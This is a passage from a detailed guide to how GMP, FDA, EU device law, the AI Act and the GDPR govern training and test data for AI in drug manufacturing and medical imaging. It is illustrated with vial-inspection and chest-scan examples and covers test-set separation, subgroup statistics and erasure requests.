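A spreadsheet in a shared folder fails this test because anyone can type over a cell and destroy the old value. Scripts can also make changes hard to trace. If an engineer renames a category and a script rewrites 4,000 labels, the log may attribute every change to "system". The team should be able to trace each change to the engineer, the version of the script and whoever approved running it.

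The correction also has consequences outside the log. If the team froze a version of the dataset on 10 March, that version still labels the speck a bubble, and the team leaves it unchanged so that it can reproduce the model it trained. The new label goes into the next version. If the photograph belongs to the test set, the model's published score was slightly wrong, and the team recalculates it. Someone should recheck other specks that Horvat called bubbles. If the vial came from a batch on sale, the quality unit has a possible defect to investigate, which is far more urgent than correcting the dataset.

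Part 11 covers electronic records that other FDA rules require, so it doesn't apply to every label in every experiment. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would not normally enforce some provisions, including the one on audit trails, while it reconsidered them. The underlying drug rules still apply, and inspectors cite companies whose staff can alter results without leaving a trace. A team may not know at the start whether its experiment will be used in manufacturing. It can't reconstruct an audit trail afterwards, so it makes sense to turn one on from the first day.

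### Signatures and validated software

Mei Tan's approval is an electronic signature. Part 11 requires it to show her printed name, the date and time, and the purpose of signing, such as review or approval. Unless she signs with a biometric such as a fingerprint, she needs two forms of identification, usually a user name and a password. The software must bind the signature to the record so that nobody can copy it onto another record. The company must verify her identity beforehand and tell the FDA that it treats electronic signatures as legally binding. Annex 11 has similar but shorter requirements.

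All of this depends on the software working correctly, so the company also has to validate it by showing with documented tests that it does what the company needs. For a labelling tool, the tests might check that the tool saves outlines exactly as labellers draw them, that labellers can't approve their own corrections, that the audit trail records every edit, and that the team can restore a backup. The amount of testing should depend on the risk. A tool that only sorts photographs for labelling needs less testing than the model that accepts or rejects vials.

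Validation applies to a particular version of the software in a particular setting. Scilife, a vendor of quality software, gives the example of a routine supplier update that replaces the detection model in a vial inspection system without changing how the screens look. The current Annex 11 already requires the factory to treat this as a controlled change, but the text dates from 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind, as European Pharmaceutical Review points out.

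### The draft Annex 22

The European Commission published a draft annex on AI on 7 July 2025, along with revisions of Annex 11 and of the GMP chapter on documentation. Inspectors from the EU's medicines regulators wrote the AI annex in cooperation with PIC/S, an international network of GMP inspectorates. Two FDA staff members serve on the drafting group, according to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers.

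PIC/S's six-page draft *Annex 22* covers models in "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Almost all of its detailed data rules concern test data, although the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes the annex as emphasising the quality of training data.

A manufacturer would start by describing the model's intended use, including every common and rare variation in its inputs. For vials, that means each type of glass, fill level, production line and defect. An expert in the process would have to approve the description before testing starts. The manufacturer would divide the variations into subgroups and set the scores the model must reach, which could differ between subgroups.

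Those scores must be at least as good as the performance of whatever the model replaces, so the manufacturer needs to know how many bad vials its human inspectors miss. Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured this.

The test data must represent the whole intended use, and each subgroup must be large enough to give a statistically reliable result. If a model catches all *n* vials with a hairline crack in the test data, its true detection rate is at least 0.05 to the power 1/*n*, with 95% confidence.

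| Cracked vials tested, all caught | Detection rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

A perfect score on ten vials is therefore weak evidence. Rare defects are the hardest to collect, so a factory may have to make defective vials on purpose to get enough examples.

The draft calls for a process that ensures test labels are correct to a very high degree, such as checks by several experts or a laboratory test. Manufacturers would have to justify every item they exclude. The draft discourages the use of generative AI to create test data or labels, so a team that labels vials with a language model would have to justify doing so.

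The strictest rules keep test data separate from training. The manufacturer must either collect the test data after training has finished or set it aside before training starts. If the data is set aside, the developers must never have had access to it, no copies may exist outside a controlled store, and the store must log every access. The manufacturer must also record when and how often it used the data, because a team that tests 30 versions and picks the best is partly fitting the model to the test. If a camera photographs one vial from 20 angles, those images should not normally be split between training and test data, for the same reason that one patient's scans shouldn't be. If a small company can't assign different staff to training and testing, anyone who might have seen the test data may work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

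Once the model is in use, the manufacturer has to monitor its performance and check whether incoming images still resemble those used in testing. Even a dimming lamp could change the results. If the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided" so that a person makes the decision.

A manufacturer may test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but it has to monitor that person's work as it would any manual process. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, describes in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* a tool that rated the seriousness of incidents at a drug company. Quality staff approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. A review of several months' ratings then showed that no incident at one site had been rated "high". That site did packaging, but the tool had been trained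 on data from a sterile production site, so the words it associated with danger rarely appeared in the packaging site's reports. This is one person's recollection, but it is a good example of an error in the training data that a reviewer can't catch by checking one case at a time.

### The dispute over generative AI

The draft applies only to models that don't change during use and that always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI, including large language models, in critical applications. They may use it elsewhere, for instance to draft a report, if qualified staff take responsibility for the output.

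The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). Industry associations asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical work under a robust risk-based framework. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports, from a talk by EMA's Brendan Cuddy, that many commenters objected to banning any named technology. They wanted the rules to depend on what a model does and how closely people supervise it. IFPMA called the draft very prescriptive and restrictive, and worried that other countries would copy it through PIC/S.

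Repeatability is a poor substitute for reliability, as the industry argues, because a vial classifier can give the same wrong answer every time. Factories also rely on human inspectors, who don't always judge the same vial the same way, and they control that risk through training and checks.

Drapeau, who thinks the draft's controls are sound for conventional models, gives better reasons to be careful. A manufacturer that uses another company's language model usually can't inspect its training data, so it can't show that the data excluded its test cases. The supplier may also change the model without the manufacturer noticing. A language model's word probabilities don't estimate whether a statement is true, so an "undecided" threshold may not work. A manufacturer could avoid unnoticed changes by running a fixed open-weight model on its own servers, and could reduce the risk of test cases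 appearing in the training data by testing on batches made after the model's release.

EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers nominated by the industry associations EFPIA, PDA and ISPE were to present their answers in an open session on the first day. The second day was a closed meeting of the drafting group. EMA listed its questions in *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development*. It asked how reliably "guardrails", the filters and checks around a model, can stop invented data, and what evidence would prove it. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

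Drapeau infers from the workshop that EMA is reconsidering the ban, but EMA has not committed itself. In February, EMA expected to publish the final Annex 22 by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the inspectors to send final texts of Annex 22, Annex 11 and the documentation chapter to the Commission in the last quarter of the year. By June, the expected publication date for Annex 22 had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026).

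As of December 2026, Annex 22 is still a draft, and the 2011 version of Annex 11 remains in force. A team that supplies data to drug makers could reasonably adopt the draft's rules on test data now, because the dispute is mostly about generative models, and IFPMA itself describes good labelling and the separation of training and test data as established practice. It would be premature to spend money assuming that generative AI will be either banned or allowed.

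### Quality systems for medical devices

Vials in a batch of a drug can differ slightly, but every copy of a program is the same, so most of the risk in medical software lies in its design. A model's training data helps determine that design, which is why device quality rules, rather than GMP, apply to diagnostic imaging datasets.

ISO 13485 sets out a quality management system for device makers, covering design, suppliers, changes, complaints and the correction of errors. The 2016 edition has no provisions specifically on training data, so each company has to work out how the general requirements apply to it. Companies that follow the European version are presumed to comply with the parts of EU device law that it covers.

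The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation made the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 compulsory in the United States and replaced most of a 1996 regulation. The FDA kept some of its own requirements, such as those on complaint records and labelling (the text on the package, not the annotation of images). Simple, low-risk devices are mostly exempt from the design requirements, but devices automated with software are not. Part 11 also applies, so the electronic records the regulation requires need the same care with signatures and changes as a drug maker's.

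Under ISO 13485, a device maker chooses suppliers according to how well they can meet its requirements and how much risk they pose. If it outsources work that affects the device, it needs a written quality agreement. Where relevant, the supplier must agree in writing to give notice before making changes that could affect whether its product meets the requirements. For a firm that outlines tumours, such a change might be new labelling instructions, or software that draws a first outline for the labeller to correct. The second change may shift the labels, because labellers tend to accept what the software suggests.

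The device maker also has to check the labels it receives. It might have its own radiologists relabel 200 scans from each delivery and reject the delivery if their labels differ too often from the labelling firm's. The firm's ISO 13485 certificate can justify fewer audits, but it doesn't show whether the labels in a particular delivery are accurate.

The design records start with the device's intended use and requirements, and include the specifications, reviews and test results that show how the company met them. The standard distinguishes verification, which shows that the product meets its specification, from validation, which shows that it works for its intended users. A model may meet its specification by finding 94% of the nodules in the test set and still fail validation because radiologists ignore its alarms. Where either kind of test needs a statistical sample, the company must explain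 its choice of sample size.

### What a new dataset version involves

The company with 60,000 chest scans from four hospitals now wants to add 15,000 scans from a fifth hospital, which uses a different make of scanner, and to correct 212 labels.

| Requirement | What the company does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier control | Evaluates the fifth hospital's data and checks a sample of the new scans | Evaluation, acceptance criteria, results |
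| Change control | Describes the change, assesses its effects and gets approval before using the new version | Reason, risk assessment, approvals |
| Design records | Gives the version a number and links it to the model trained on it | Sources, exclusions, labelling instructions, test results |

The company has to assess whether the change affects the device's risks or any copies already sold. Adding a hospital could make the model worse for the first four hospitals, so the company tests the new model on each hospital's data separately. If nine of the corrected labels are in the test set, the company also retests the old model on the corrected set, so that both models are scored against the same labels.

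The 212 corrections may deserve more attention than the 15,000 new scans. If they are isolated mistakes, the company only has to record them. But if 180 of them come from one labeller who misunderstood the instructions, the company has to check whether that labeller's other work is also wrong, correct the cause, and consider whether the model already in hospitals misses nodules as a result. If it does, the company may have to warn its customers and report to regulators.

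Most dataset changes are minor. If the team corrects a misspelled hospital name in the file descriptions, a short note explaining why the model needs no retraining or retesting should be enough. A good procedure sorts changes by risk in advance, so that minor corrections don't go to a review board.

The company must keep these records for the lifetime of the device, and for at least two years after releasing it, which can complicate a patient's request for erasure.

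## What device regulators and AI law require of the data itself

The rules covered so far mostly govern how a team obtains, protects and documents its data. Device regulators also want to know whether the data represents the patients on whom doctors will use the product, whether the labels are right, and whether the company tested its model fairly. The EU's AI Act will impose explicit legal duties on these points.

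### What the FDA wants to know about a dataset

Before selling an AI device in the United States, most companies must send the FDA evidence, usually to show that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. No FDA regulation lists what the training or test data must contain, so companies learn what the agency expects from its guidance and its reviewers' questions.

The most detailed account is the FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the 67-page draft covers a device's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. The FDA asks companies to describe roughly the following about their data.

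| Subject | What the company describes |
|---|---|
| Source | Which hospitals supplied the data, when, with what equipment, and which patients the team left out |
| Patient mix | Age, sex, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, compared with the American patients the device is for |
| Reference labels | Who or what decided the right answer, with what training and instructions, and how the team settled disagreements |
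| Separation | How the team kept test cases away from the people developing the model |
| Results | Performance overall and in subgroups, with the statistical uncertainty of each figure |

The FDA calls the answer a device is tested against the "reference standard". For lung nodules, it might be the majority view of three radiologists, in which case the FDA would want to know how often they disagreed. If they split on a fifth of the scans, a detector's 95% agreement with the majority is weaker evidence of its accuracy, because the majority could be wrong on some of those scans.

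Training and test data can be too alike even when no patient appears in both. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from a New York hospital, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also found that a network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, so a model could score well by recognising New York X-rays and predicting pneumonia for them. A company can catch this by testing on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data.

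AI developers use "validation" for the data on which they tune a model, while the FDA uses it for the final demonstration that a device works. If a company tells an FDA reviewer that it tuned the model on its "validation set", the reviewer may think the company improperly used its final test data for tuning.

The draft isn't binding and may change. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) warned that the Trump administration's executive order on AI might lead the FDA to revise it. The final version is on the FDA's B-list of planned device guidance, which the agency will publish if resources permit. Some coverage makes the draft sound final. Fox's headline, *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*, refers to a separate document on planned changes, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the draft's approach as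 the FDA's "new" guidance. Hogan Lovells is probably right, though, that the agency increasingly expects companies to follow this approach.

### The test data behind an eye-screening device

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first device allowed to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the image, so its test data had to be convincing.

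The company froze the software before testing it on new patients, so the test cases could not have leaked into training. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics, the kind of place where doctors would use the product. About 29% were Black and 16% were Hispanic. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin set the reference standard, using wider photographs and a second type of scan that the software did not receive.

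Of the 819 patients with usable results from both, 198 had disease serious enough to refer. The software detected 173 of them, or 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 89.5%. With 198 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 82% to 91%.

Subgroup figures are much less certain. If 30 of the patients with disease were Hispanic and the software caught 26, its rate in that group would also be 87%, but the confidence interval would run from about 70% to 95%. To rule out a serious weakness, the company would need several times as many Hispanic patients with the disease. A test set that matches the population may therefore have too few patients from small groups, so a team often has to include more of them than their share of the population and weight the overall result to correct for it.

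Most AI devices reach the market on evidence from existing images, which is much cheaper than running a new trial, and the public learns little about those images. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the patients' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% didn't report their ages. The FDA's reviewers may have seen more than the summaries contain, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device usually can't. The 2025 draft suggests that companies publish a "model card", a short statement of what the model does, what data it was built on and where it performs worse.

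### Planning changes to a dataset in advance

A device maker normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining on new data can be such a change. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so the company can make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

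The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates it to 18 August 2025, after an earlier version in December 2024. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the company with 60,000 chest scans had foreseen wanting to add a fifth hospital with a different make of scanner, its plan might look like this.

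- **Change:** retrain the nodule detector on scans from additional makes of scanner.
- **Data:** at least 3,000 scans from each new make, from two or more hospitals, labelled under the existing instructions.
- **Test:** a separate set for each make, which the developers can't open.
- **Pass mark:** at least 92% of nodules found on the new scanner, and a drop of no more than one percentage point on any older one.
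- **Failure:** the company doesn't release the new version.

The figures are invented, but a real plan needs figures this specific because the FDA agrees to the method and the pass mark before the data exists. A promise to "retrain as new data becomes available" is too vague. The protocol should also limit how often the company can reuse the same test scans, or provide for fresh ones.

A plan can't extend the device's intended use. If the FDA cleared the detector for adults, the company needs a new submission to offer it for children, no matter how many children's scans it has collected.

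### Good machine learning practice

The FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the UK published ten principles of good machine learning practice in October 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted its own version in January 2025. The principles aren't binding, and the original text is only about a page long. They are useful mainly because regulators in many countries now start from the same questions.

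Under the principles, study participants and datasets should represent the intended patients. Training and test data should be independent, and the team should consider whether shared patients, sites or imaging methods could connect them. Zech's network shows the risk of overlooking the site. The team should use the best available methods to set reference labels and should test the model under realistic clinical conditions. After release, the team should monitor the model and manage the risks of retraining, such as overfitting or a gradual shift in the data.

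The principles set no minimum number of patients or maximum error rate, so two companies could follow all ten and produce datasets of very different quality.

### What European device law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, and its counterpart for laboratory tests, including software that reads tissue slides, since May 2022. Neither has a provision on training data. Both require a device to perform reliably and its maker to develop software according to the state of the art, manage risks, and verify and validate the result. The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation to gather evidence that the device works safely in its intended patients, and must keep that evidence current after sale.

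Software that informs diagnosis or treatment nearly always falls into a class that needs approval from a notified body, a private assessor that national authorities designate. The notified body reads the technical file and audits the quality system. It can ask about the data because the data is the maker's basis for expecting the device to work. Associations of notified bodies have published a questionnaire for this purpose, which covers how the maker collected and labelled its data and kept the test set separate.

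A European company already has to justify its dataset, but only as part of a larger argument about the device. If the clinical results are good, the regulation gives an assessor limited grounds to object to the training set.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act directly regulates the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems. "Validation" here has the meaning AI developers give it. If a system involves no training, the article covers only its test data.

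Paragraph 2 lists eight matters a company must manage in a way that suits the system's purpose. For the nodule detector, they raise questions like these.

| Matter | Question for the company |
|---|---|
| Design choices | Why CT scans from these four hospitals? |
| Collection and origin | Where did each scan come from, and why did the hospital take it? |
| Preparation | Who outlined the nodules, and what did the team clean or discard? |
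| Assumptions | Does an outline mark a nodule, or only what a radiologist noticed? |
| Quantity and suitability | Are there enough scans with very small nodules? |
| Possible bias | Could the data lead to worse care for some patients? |
| Measures against bias | What has the company done about it? |
| Gaps | What is still missing, and how will the company get it? |

The question about assumptions is easy to skip. If the team counts only the nodules that radiologists outlined, the detector will learn to miss whatever radiologists miss, and its test score will still look high. Biopsies and later scans can reveal some of the missed nodules.

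Under paragraph 3, the data must suit the system's purpose and represent the people it is meant for well enough. It must also be complete and without errors "to the best extent possible".

Relevance is the simplest requirement. Scans of patients with known cancer may be irrelevant to a tool for screening healthy smokers, whose nodules are smaller and mostly harmless.

The Act doesn't say how representative the data must be. Suppose 1% of the company's scans come from patients under 40, who make up 8% of those the hospitals will scan. This may hardly matter if nodules look much the same at every age. But if younger patients tend to have a different kind of nodule, the gap probably matters, and the company should either collect more scans from them or state that the detector isn't for people under 40. The company can combine datasets to meet the requirement, so the fifth hospital's scans may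 fill a gap in those from the first four.

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 required data to be "free of errors and complete", without qualification. No large medical dataset could have met that standard, since doctors disagree and some diagnoses turn out wrong years later. Under the softer wording, a company has to show that it took the steps a careful team would, such as having two people label each scan and correcting the records when biopsy results arrive. A team that knows about 212 wrong labels and leaves them in place will struggle to show that it did its best. The Act's recitals, which explain the law's aims, add that the requirement shouldn't stop a team from using privacy techniques, so blurring a face does not count as an error.

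Paragraph 4 deals with the setting in which people will use the system. In Ohio, a common fungal infection called histoplasmosis leaves harmless nodules in many people's lungs. A detector trained there may learn to dismiss small, calcified spots too readily for European countries where the infection is rare. A company that brings American data to Europe should therefore check its results on European patients, even if the scanners and patients' ages match those in Europe.

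### Checking for bias with sensitive data

The duty to look for bias covers harm to people's health and safety, negative effects on their fundamental rights, and unlawful discrimination. The Act emphasizes this duty for systems whose output affects their later input. For example, if radiologists tend to accept the detector's outlines and the company uses them as labels for the next version, that version will be trained to treat the detector's mistakes as correct.

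A company may not be able to find bias against an ethnic group without knowing which patients belong to it. Ethnicity, like health, is among the "special categories" of data that the GDPR protects most strictly. Article 4a of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, added by the July 2026 amendment, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases, and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It replaces a similar permission in Article 10.

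The Commission wanted a looser test for using sensitive personal data to correct bias. Data protection authorities objected in January, according to the National Law Review (2026), and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers restored the strict necessity test for all systems, high-risk or not. A company has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, wouldn't do the job. It must restrict and record access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. A team that has already removed ethnicity from its data for privacy reasons can't check that data for ethnic bias.

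A company that meets these requirements still needs its two legal grounds for training on patients' scans, because the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the GDPR in place apart from narrow exceptions such as Article 4a. The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that trains a nodule detector for its own studies doesn't have to comply with Article 10, but a company that later turns the detector into a product does, and will need to know how the university chose and labelled its scans.

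### Who checks, and from when

An AI medical device is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it needs a notified body's approval under device law. The same notified body checks both sets of requirements in one procedure, and the Act entitles it to full access to the training, validation and test data. Many hospital licences don't let a company show the scans to anyone else, so new licences should let the notified body see them. A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

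The July amendment postponed these duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new date for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, such as software for hiring or border control, is 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the same division.

A few health products could fall under both. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026), from a Portuguese technology institute, notes that Annex III may include some medical devices. The most likely example is software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, because Annex III lists emergency triage. Makers of such software would be wise to prepare for December 2027 unless the Commission confirms the later date.

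According to Cooley, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company might therefore rush its detector to market in July 2028 to avoid Article 10 for a while. But if retraining later changed the design significantly, the full requirements would apply, including to any old scans still in the training set. Recording where scans came from is much easier when they arrive than four years later.

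### Standards that fill in the detail

The Act doesn't specify how many scans are enough or how to measure representativeness. Several standards are meant to help companies with these questions.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it uses a documented cycle and a reference list of controls. Some of these controls deal with how the organisation acquires data, defines its quality, records its origin and prepares it for use. The organisation sets its own quality requirements. A certificate shows that it has these requirements and a system for checking them, so a buyer learns little from the certificate about any particular dataset.

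The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers the quality of the data itself. Its first four parts appeared in 2024 and a fifth, on governance, in 2025. Part 2 defines measures for qualities such as accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness. If 57,000 of the company's 60,000 scans record the patient's age, for instance, that field is 95% complete. Other parts set requirements for managing data quality and describe the process, including labelling. Teams can use the series to calculate and report these figures in a common way, but each team has to decide what figure is good enough.

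IEEE 2801, published in 2022 by the engineers' association IEEE, is the only one of the three written for medicine. It recommends a quality management system for medical AI datasets, from collection to storage and updating. It covers the annotators' qualifications, training, tools and working environment, which matters when someone is looking for faint shadows on a screen. It's a recommended practice, so it gives advice rather than requirements, and neither the FDA nor the EU makes companies follow it. A small dataset team would probably find it more useful than ISO/IEC 42001, unless a customer has asked for a certificate.

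None of these standards gives a company the presumption of conformity with Article 10. CEN and CENELEC are drafting two European standards for that purpose, one on the quality and governance of datasets and one on managing bias, but neither was finished in October 2026. In the meantime, a team can use ISO/IEC 5259 to organise its evidence, though it will probably have to redo some of the calculations when the European standards are published.

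### Whether device law is enough

Manufacturers argue that device law already deals with bad data. They say that a detector trained on the wrong patients will perform badly, that the clinical evaluation should reveal this, and that notified bodies already ask about datasets. On this view, Article 10 of the AI Act mostly adds a second set of documents about the same scans. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* describes the Act as a new layer on top of device law and says manufacturers must show compliance with both. The German manufacturers' association ZVEI wants the whole approval procedure in device law to prevent contradictions and double regulation (E-HEALTH-COM, 2026).

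The Commission took up this idea in December 2025. Its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) on medical devices would move those rules from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As Osborne Clarke explains, the Act would then apply to devices only to a limited extent. Article 10 would no longer bind device makers directly.

Lawyers and assessors differ somewhat on what would replace it. According to Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would have to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts further rules under device law. A regulatory specialist at the testing company TÜV SÜD, quoted by the professional society RAPS, expects the requirements to move into Annex I of the device regulations. Either way, companies wouldn't know the exact data requirements until the new text was written.

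The European Parliament supported the move in March 2026, during negotiations on the July amendment, but dropped it in the early May deal with national governments. Machinery did move to Section B. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reports that medical technologies stay under parallel requirements and that the later date was one of the association's key recommendations.

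The separate proposal on device law is still pending, and according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), it will probably be the main forum for settling the overlap. The Parliament's health committee approved it on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing bodies, including some that earn money from independent checks, warned the same day that fewer such checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its mention of exemptions suggests that the move to Section B has survived. The Parliament and national governments still have to agree on a final text, so for now companies should plan on Article 10 applying from August 2028.

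*Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, warns of fragmentation, legal uncertainty and inconsistent standards between sectors. It adds that uncertainty could slow the adoption of medical AI, because doctors and patients need to trust it first. This is a fair reply to the claim that exemptions help innovation, although two overlapping laws also create uncertainty.

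The better argument for Article 10 is that good overall results can hide a bad dataset. Suppose a detector finds 94% of the 400 nodules in a clinical study. If 20 of the nodules were in patients from one ethnic minority and the detector found only 14 of those (70%), it would still have found about 95% of the rest. A good assessor under device law would ask about the six it missed, but Article 10 requires the company to look for the problem without being asked.

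The current device regulations don't contain this duty. Lawmakers could add it, and a single text would spare companies some paperwork, but the proposal leaves much of the detail for later. Until they do, manufacturers have a stronger argument about duplicated documents than about bias. The uncertainty matters little to a dataset team that records its sources, labelling methods, patient mix and subgroup results now, because the FDA, a notified body and Article 10 all call for them.

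## Where the rules collide, followed through one dataset

An invented company in Dublin is building software that spots a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and wants to sell it in both the EU and the United States. Its dataset has 50,000 X-rays, 40,000 from hospitals in Ohio, Texas and Oregon and 10,000 from hospitals in Ghent and Porto. The people and figures that follow are also invented, but the rules are as they stand in December 2026, plus the AI Act's duties for medical devices, which start on 2 August 2028.

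The Ohio and Texas hospitals de-identify their X-rays and license them to the company. The Oregon hospital has nobody to de-identify its X-rays, so it hires the company to do it as its business associate, and their agreement lets the company keep the de-identified copies. The hospitals in Ghent and Porto ask each patient for explicit consent, replace the names with codes and keep the keys to the codes. A contractor in Hyderabad then labels the X-rays. Two radiologists read each one separately and a senior radiologist decides the final label, so every X-ray has three labels.

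| Stage | Regimes that apply |
|---|---|
| Intake | HIPAA and state law; GDPR; the US rule on bulk sensitive data; hospital contracts |
| De-identification | HIPAA's two tests; the GDPR's test for anonymity |
| Labelling | GDPR limits on exports; the US bulk data rule, if the contractor has Chinese owners, for example; ISO 13485 supplier controls; ISO/IEC 27001, if a hospital's contract requires it |
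| Training | GDPR purpose limits and minimisation; device design rules; Article 10 of the AI Act |
| Release | FDA review; EU device law; AI Act |
| Archive | Record-keeping rules in device law and the AI Act; GDPR storage limits and erasure; contract terms on returning data |

GMP never applies because nobody uses the X-rays to make a medicine. The GDPR applies at every stage because the company is based in the EU, and it covers even the de-identified American X-rays if the company could reasonably identify the patients.

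### Repetition and contradiction

Most of the overlaps in the table are repeated requirements. For example, one good record of where the X-rays came from can satisfy the FDA, ISO 13485 and Article 10. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a commentary on joint guidance from the EU's device and AI bodies, explains that device makers can keep their AI Act documents inside their existing quality system and technical file.

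Two rules contradict each other only if the company cannot satisfy both. If one is stricter, following it satisfies both. Five pairs of duties look contradictory at first. In most of these pairs, one law contains an exemption or the duties cover different things.

### Deleting data and keeping records

Article 5 of the GDPR lets the company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 lets patients ask the company to erase their data. Other rules require the company to keep records for years.

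| Rule | What the company keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU device law, Article 10(8) | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity, certificates | 10 years after the last device goes on the market (15 for implants) |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and quality system documentation, notified body decisions | 10 years after the AI system goes on the market |
| US device quality regulation | Quality and design records | The device's lifetime, and at least two years from release |
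| HIPAA Security Rule, for the Oregon work | Policies and risk analyses | Six years |

The European periods in the device regulation (EUR-Lex, 2017) and the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 18*) start at different times. If the company sells the software from 2029 to 2036, the AI Act's period could end in 2039, but the device regulation's runs until 2046.

Both European duties cover documents about the product. The AI Act requires technical documentation that describes the training data, its origin and the labelling method, but it doesn't require the company to archive every X-ray for ten years. The company can delete one patient's images and still keep its description of the 50,000 X-rays, so the conflict is much narrower than it first appears.

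The GDPR deals with much of what remains. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), which reports on checks by 32 data protection authorities, lists five exceptions to the right to erasure. Three could matter to the company: a legal obligation to keep the data, scientific research, and legal claims.

The legal obligation has to come from EU or member state law, so American record-keeping rules don't count. If an FDA inspector asked for an X-ray that a Belgian patient had told the company to erase, the company could not satisfy both. It can avoid this conflict by using only American X-rays in the tests it submits to the FDA, which wants evidence about American patients anyway.

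### One patient's request, in numbers

Els Maes, a patient in Ghent, withdraws her consent. The company holds four of her X-rays and their twelve labels, 16 items in total. All four X-rays are in the training data because the team keeps each patient's images together. They appear in three versions of the dataset.

- **Version 1** has two of her X-rays and six labels. The company used it for an experiment and never sold the resulting model.
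- **Version 2** has three X-rays and nine labels. The company trained the model now on sale with it.
- **Version 3** has all four X-rays and twelve labels. The company hasn't trained a model with it yet.

If each version is a full copy, the company has to find 9 X-ray files and 27 label entries, 36 in all. If it stores each item once and treats a version as a list of items, it has to delete 16 items and update 36 references.

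Maes writes to the hospital because it has the key. The hospital finds her code and passes the request to the company, which has one month to answer her, or up to three for a complicated case.

| What the company holds | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 8 | Delete |
| Version 2 | 12 | Delete, unless the company can justify keeping them |
| Version 3 | 16 | Delete before training |
| Backups | Copies of all 36 | Let them expire on schedule, and delete her data again after any restore |
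| Description of version 2 and its test results | None that identify her | Keep |
| Note of the erasure | One | Keep, with the date and the number of items but no patient code |
| Model on sale | Unclear | Keep, if the company can show that it is anonymous |

The company can keep version 2 intact only if an exception applies. The research exception is unlikely to cover a commercial product with no published study. The legal claims exception could apply if, for instance, another patient is suing over a missed diagnosis and the training data is evidence. A vague fear of being sued is a much weaker basis. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which deals with reconstructing losses caused by AI, recommends keeping only what a reconstruction would need, for a period tied to the time limits for claims, and writing down the legal basis in advance.

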